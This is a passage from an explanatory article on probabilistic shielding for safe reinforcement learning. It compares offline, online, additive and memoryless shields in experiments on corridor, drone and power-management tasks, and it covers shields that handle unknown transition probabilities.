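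The method is similar to that of Junges and colleagues, who enlarge a permissive policy one action at a time, but it adds distributions after particular histories instead of actions in states. The check in step 3 uses Bellman equations on a tree of the logged histories. At each history, the program takes the maximum over the logged choices that the shield allows, and it uses the minimum risk wherever a run leaves the tree.

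Every intermediate shield is safe, and for each choice processed so far, it makes the same decision as some saturated shield. A shield therefore doesn't have to be saturated everywhere to allow as much as possible on the histories the agent has actually produced.

The order of the log affects which actions the shield accepts. If the risky action in the left room comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one in the right room. An early entry of little value can therefore use up allowed risk that a more useful later entry would have needed. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter out less useful choices at the start.

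An *online* version needs no log. It starts by allowing only minimum-risk actions, records the agent's proposals during each episode (one run from start to finish), and adds them to the allowed actions when the episode ends. The agent therefore can't take a risky action the first time it proposes it, but it can from the next episode on if the addition is safe.

Updating the shield immediately saves the agent from waiting, but it breaks the guarantee even though every shield in the sequence is safe. Suppose that agent C starts its first episode and chance leads it to the left room. The program calculates a worst-case risk of 0.5 for the risky action there and allows it. It would have done the same if chance had led C to the right room. C takes the risky action in either case, so the episode has a risk of 1.

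Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the random transition to a room. With immediate updates, each branch gets its own safe shield, and the agent's overall behaviour complies with none of them.

### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks:

- a slippery corridor with a pit, on a grid of 5 by 3 cells
- a drone delivery task with about 1,900 states, in which the drone has to avoid crashing into other drones
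- a larger version of the drone task with about 87,000 states
- a power-management task with 797 states, in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out

Each task had three agents. The greedy agent maximised its reward without regard for safety, the timid agent had trained with rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose uniformly among the available actions. With three thresholds per task, there were 36 combinations. The researchers built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour, and episodes lasted 50 steps.

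The table gives the agent's risk under each shield and, in brackets, the share of actions the shield allowed. The additive shield uses the tolerance rule, and the last column shows a memoryless version of the offline shield.

| Task and agent | Threshold | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.044 (84.4%) |
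| Power, random | 0.05 | 0.131 | 0 (79.8%) | 0.131 (about 100%) | 0.006 (84.1%) | 0.037 (98.9%) |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) | 0.100 (20.2%) | 0 (2.0%) |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (20.7%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.200 (65.6%) | 0.054 (23.9%) |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 (72.2%) | 0.052 (83.9%) | 0 (72.2%) | 0.027 (81.2%) |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16.0%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) | 0 (16.0%) |

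The additive shield exceeds the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the top row, it leaves the greedy agent's risk at 0.479, nearly ten times the threshold, because it blocks almost nothing. In the corridor at a threshold of 0.1, it blocks every risky action, as the classical shield does. The offline shield uses the permitted risk in both cases.

In the bottom two rows, the additive shield allows more actions than the offline one and still stays within the threshold. The additive rule doesn't guarantee that the threshold will hold, so an engineer could only find this out by checking the shielded agent afterwards. The multiplicative rule behaves exactly like the classical shield in all 36 combinations, because every task has a policy with no risk.

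The optimistic shield does badly with random agents, whose behaviour spreads over many branches. In the corridor, it lowers the random agent's risk only from 0.733 to 0.731 at a threshold of 0.05. In the large drone task, the random agent still has a risk of 0.785 at a threshold of 0.01. The pessimistic shield is rarely more permissive than the classical one.

Memory usually helps, but the memoryless shield allows more than the offline one in 8 of the 36 combinations. Six of these are in the power-management task, and the other two involve the random agent in the small drone task. A memoryless shield learns faster because a choice it accepts in a state applies every time the agent returns there. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so a shield that treats each history separately can rarely reuse what it has learned. Even after a million steps, the offline shield in the fifth row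 allows no more than the classical one.

The online shield comes close to the offline one in most tests. For the greedy agent in the power-management task, it allows 83.9% of actions with a risk of 0.047. Most offline shields were close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data.

The constructed shields add moderate overhead. Including the simulation itself, the classical shield handles 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The constructed shields are slower partly because they solve a small linear program at each decision to check whether the proposal is an average of distributions they already allow. (An average can't be riskier than the riskiest distribution in it.) They need up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the classical shield. In the power-management task, dropping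 the history reduces memory use from 391 to 27 megabytes. Long episodes also slow the online shield, which in the small drone task drops from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

These tests show that safe shields can be practical in models of this size. They don't show how much reward an agent could earn if it trained behind such a shield, because the agents' policies were fixed before the shields were applied.

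### Asking the agent for more information

The impossibility theorem assumes that the agent reveals only its current distribution. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also requires the agent to choose a safety level for every possible next state. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5 and has to declare a level for each room before chance picks one. The average of the two can't exceed 0.5, and taking the risky action for certain requires a level of 1. Agent A can declare 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and B can do the reverse. C would have to declare 1 for both, which the shield doesn't allow.

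The declarations contain information that the history leaves out: how much risk the agent intends to take on the other branch. In the crossings example, an agent that goes fast with probability 0.5 at the first crossing can declare a level of at most about 0.053 for the second, so it can go fast there with probability at most 0.526. The half-and-half agent stays within this limit, but the agent that always goes fast at the second crossing exceeds it.

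In exchange, the agent has to output a number for each possible next state as well as an action. An agent that trains with the shield from the beginning can do this, but an agent already trained without it doesn't output these numbers. The shield also has to reject any level below the state's minimum risk, since no policy could keep the risk that low. The method therefore computes upper bounds on the minimum risks with sound variants of value iteration.

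*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as Heck and colleagues' paper, proves under mild assumptions that every policy its shield admits is safe and that the shield admits every safe policy. This seems to contradict the theorem, but the two results are compatible if the agent again declares its risk in advance, as in the earlier method by the same first author, because the shield then has information that the theorem assumes it lacks.

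### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues' shields all assume a fully known MDP. An error in the transition probabilities can make the minimum and maximum risks wrong, and therefore every budget as well. Heck and colleagues suggest combining the shields with methods that learn the model and come with formal guarantees of its accuracy.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from sampled transitions and computes a set of possible transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. A policy counts as safe only if it stays within the threshold even under the worst probabilities in the set. The guarantee therefore holds with high confidence both during and after learning. With few samples the set is large, so the shield may block a policy that is actually safe, but it becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate.

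*ProSh* uses no model, only a learned estimate of the future safety cost, called a backup critic. It guarantees an upper bound on the expected cost, and this bound depends only on how accurate the estimate is. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an agent that hasn't yet learned much about its environment.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, doesn't guarantee strong safety, because its shield evaluates each state separately. The shield has a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. In the standard setting, the program estimates an interval for each probability and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes from the worst values in those intervals.

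The results, averaged over 100 repetitions, are mixed. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy fails in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with one. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy fails in about 8% of episodes even with a shield meant to keep failures to at most 5%. The failure rate also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In a task where the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps each, it takes the dangerous road and fails in 40.1% of episodes if the shield looks 75 steps ahead or fewer. If the shield looks 100 steps ahead, the agent takes the safe road and never fails.

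An agent that takes only the actions its shield allows may never gather the data that would show a forbidden action to be safe. The agent therefore picks at random from all available actions, including forbidden ones, in 5% of its steps. When it picked at random from only the allowed actions in those steps, it missed better routes in two of the five tasks.
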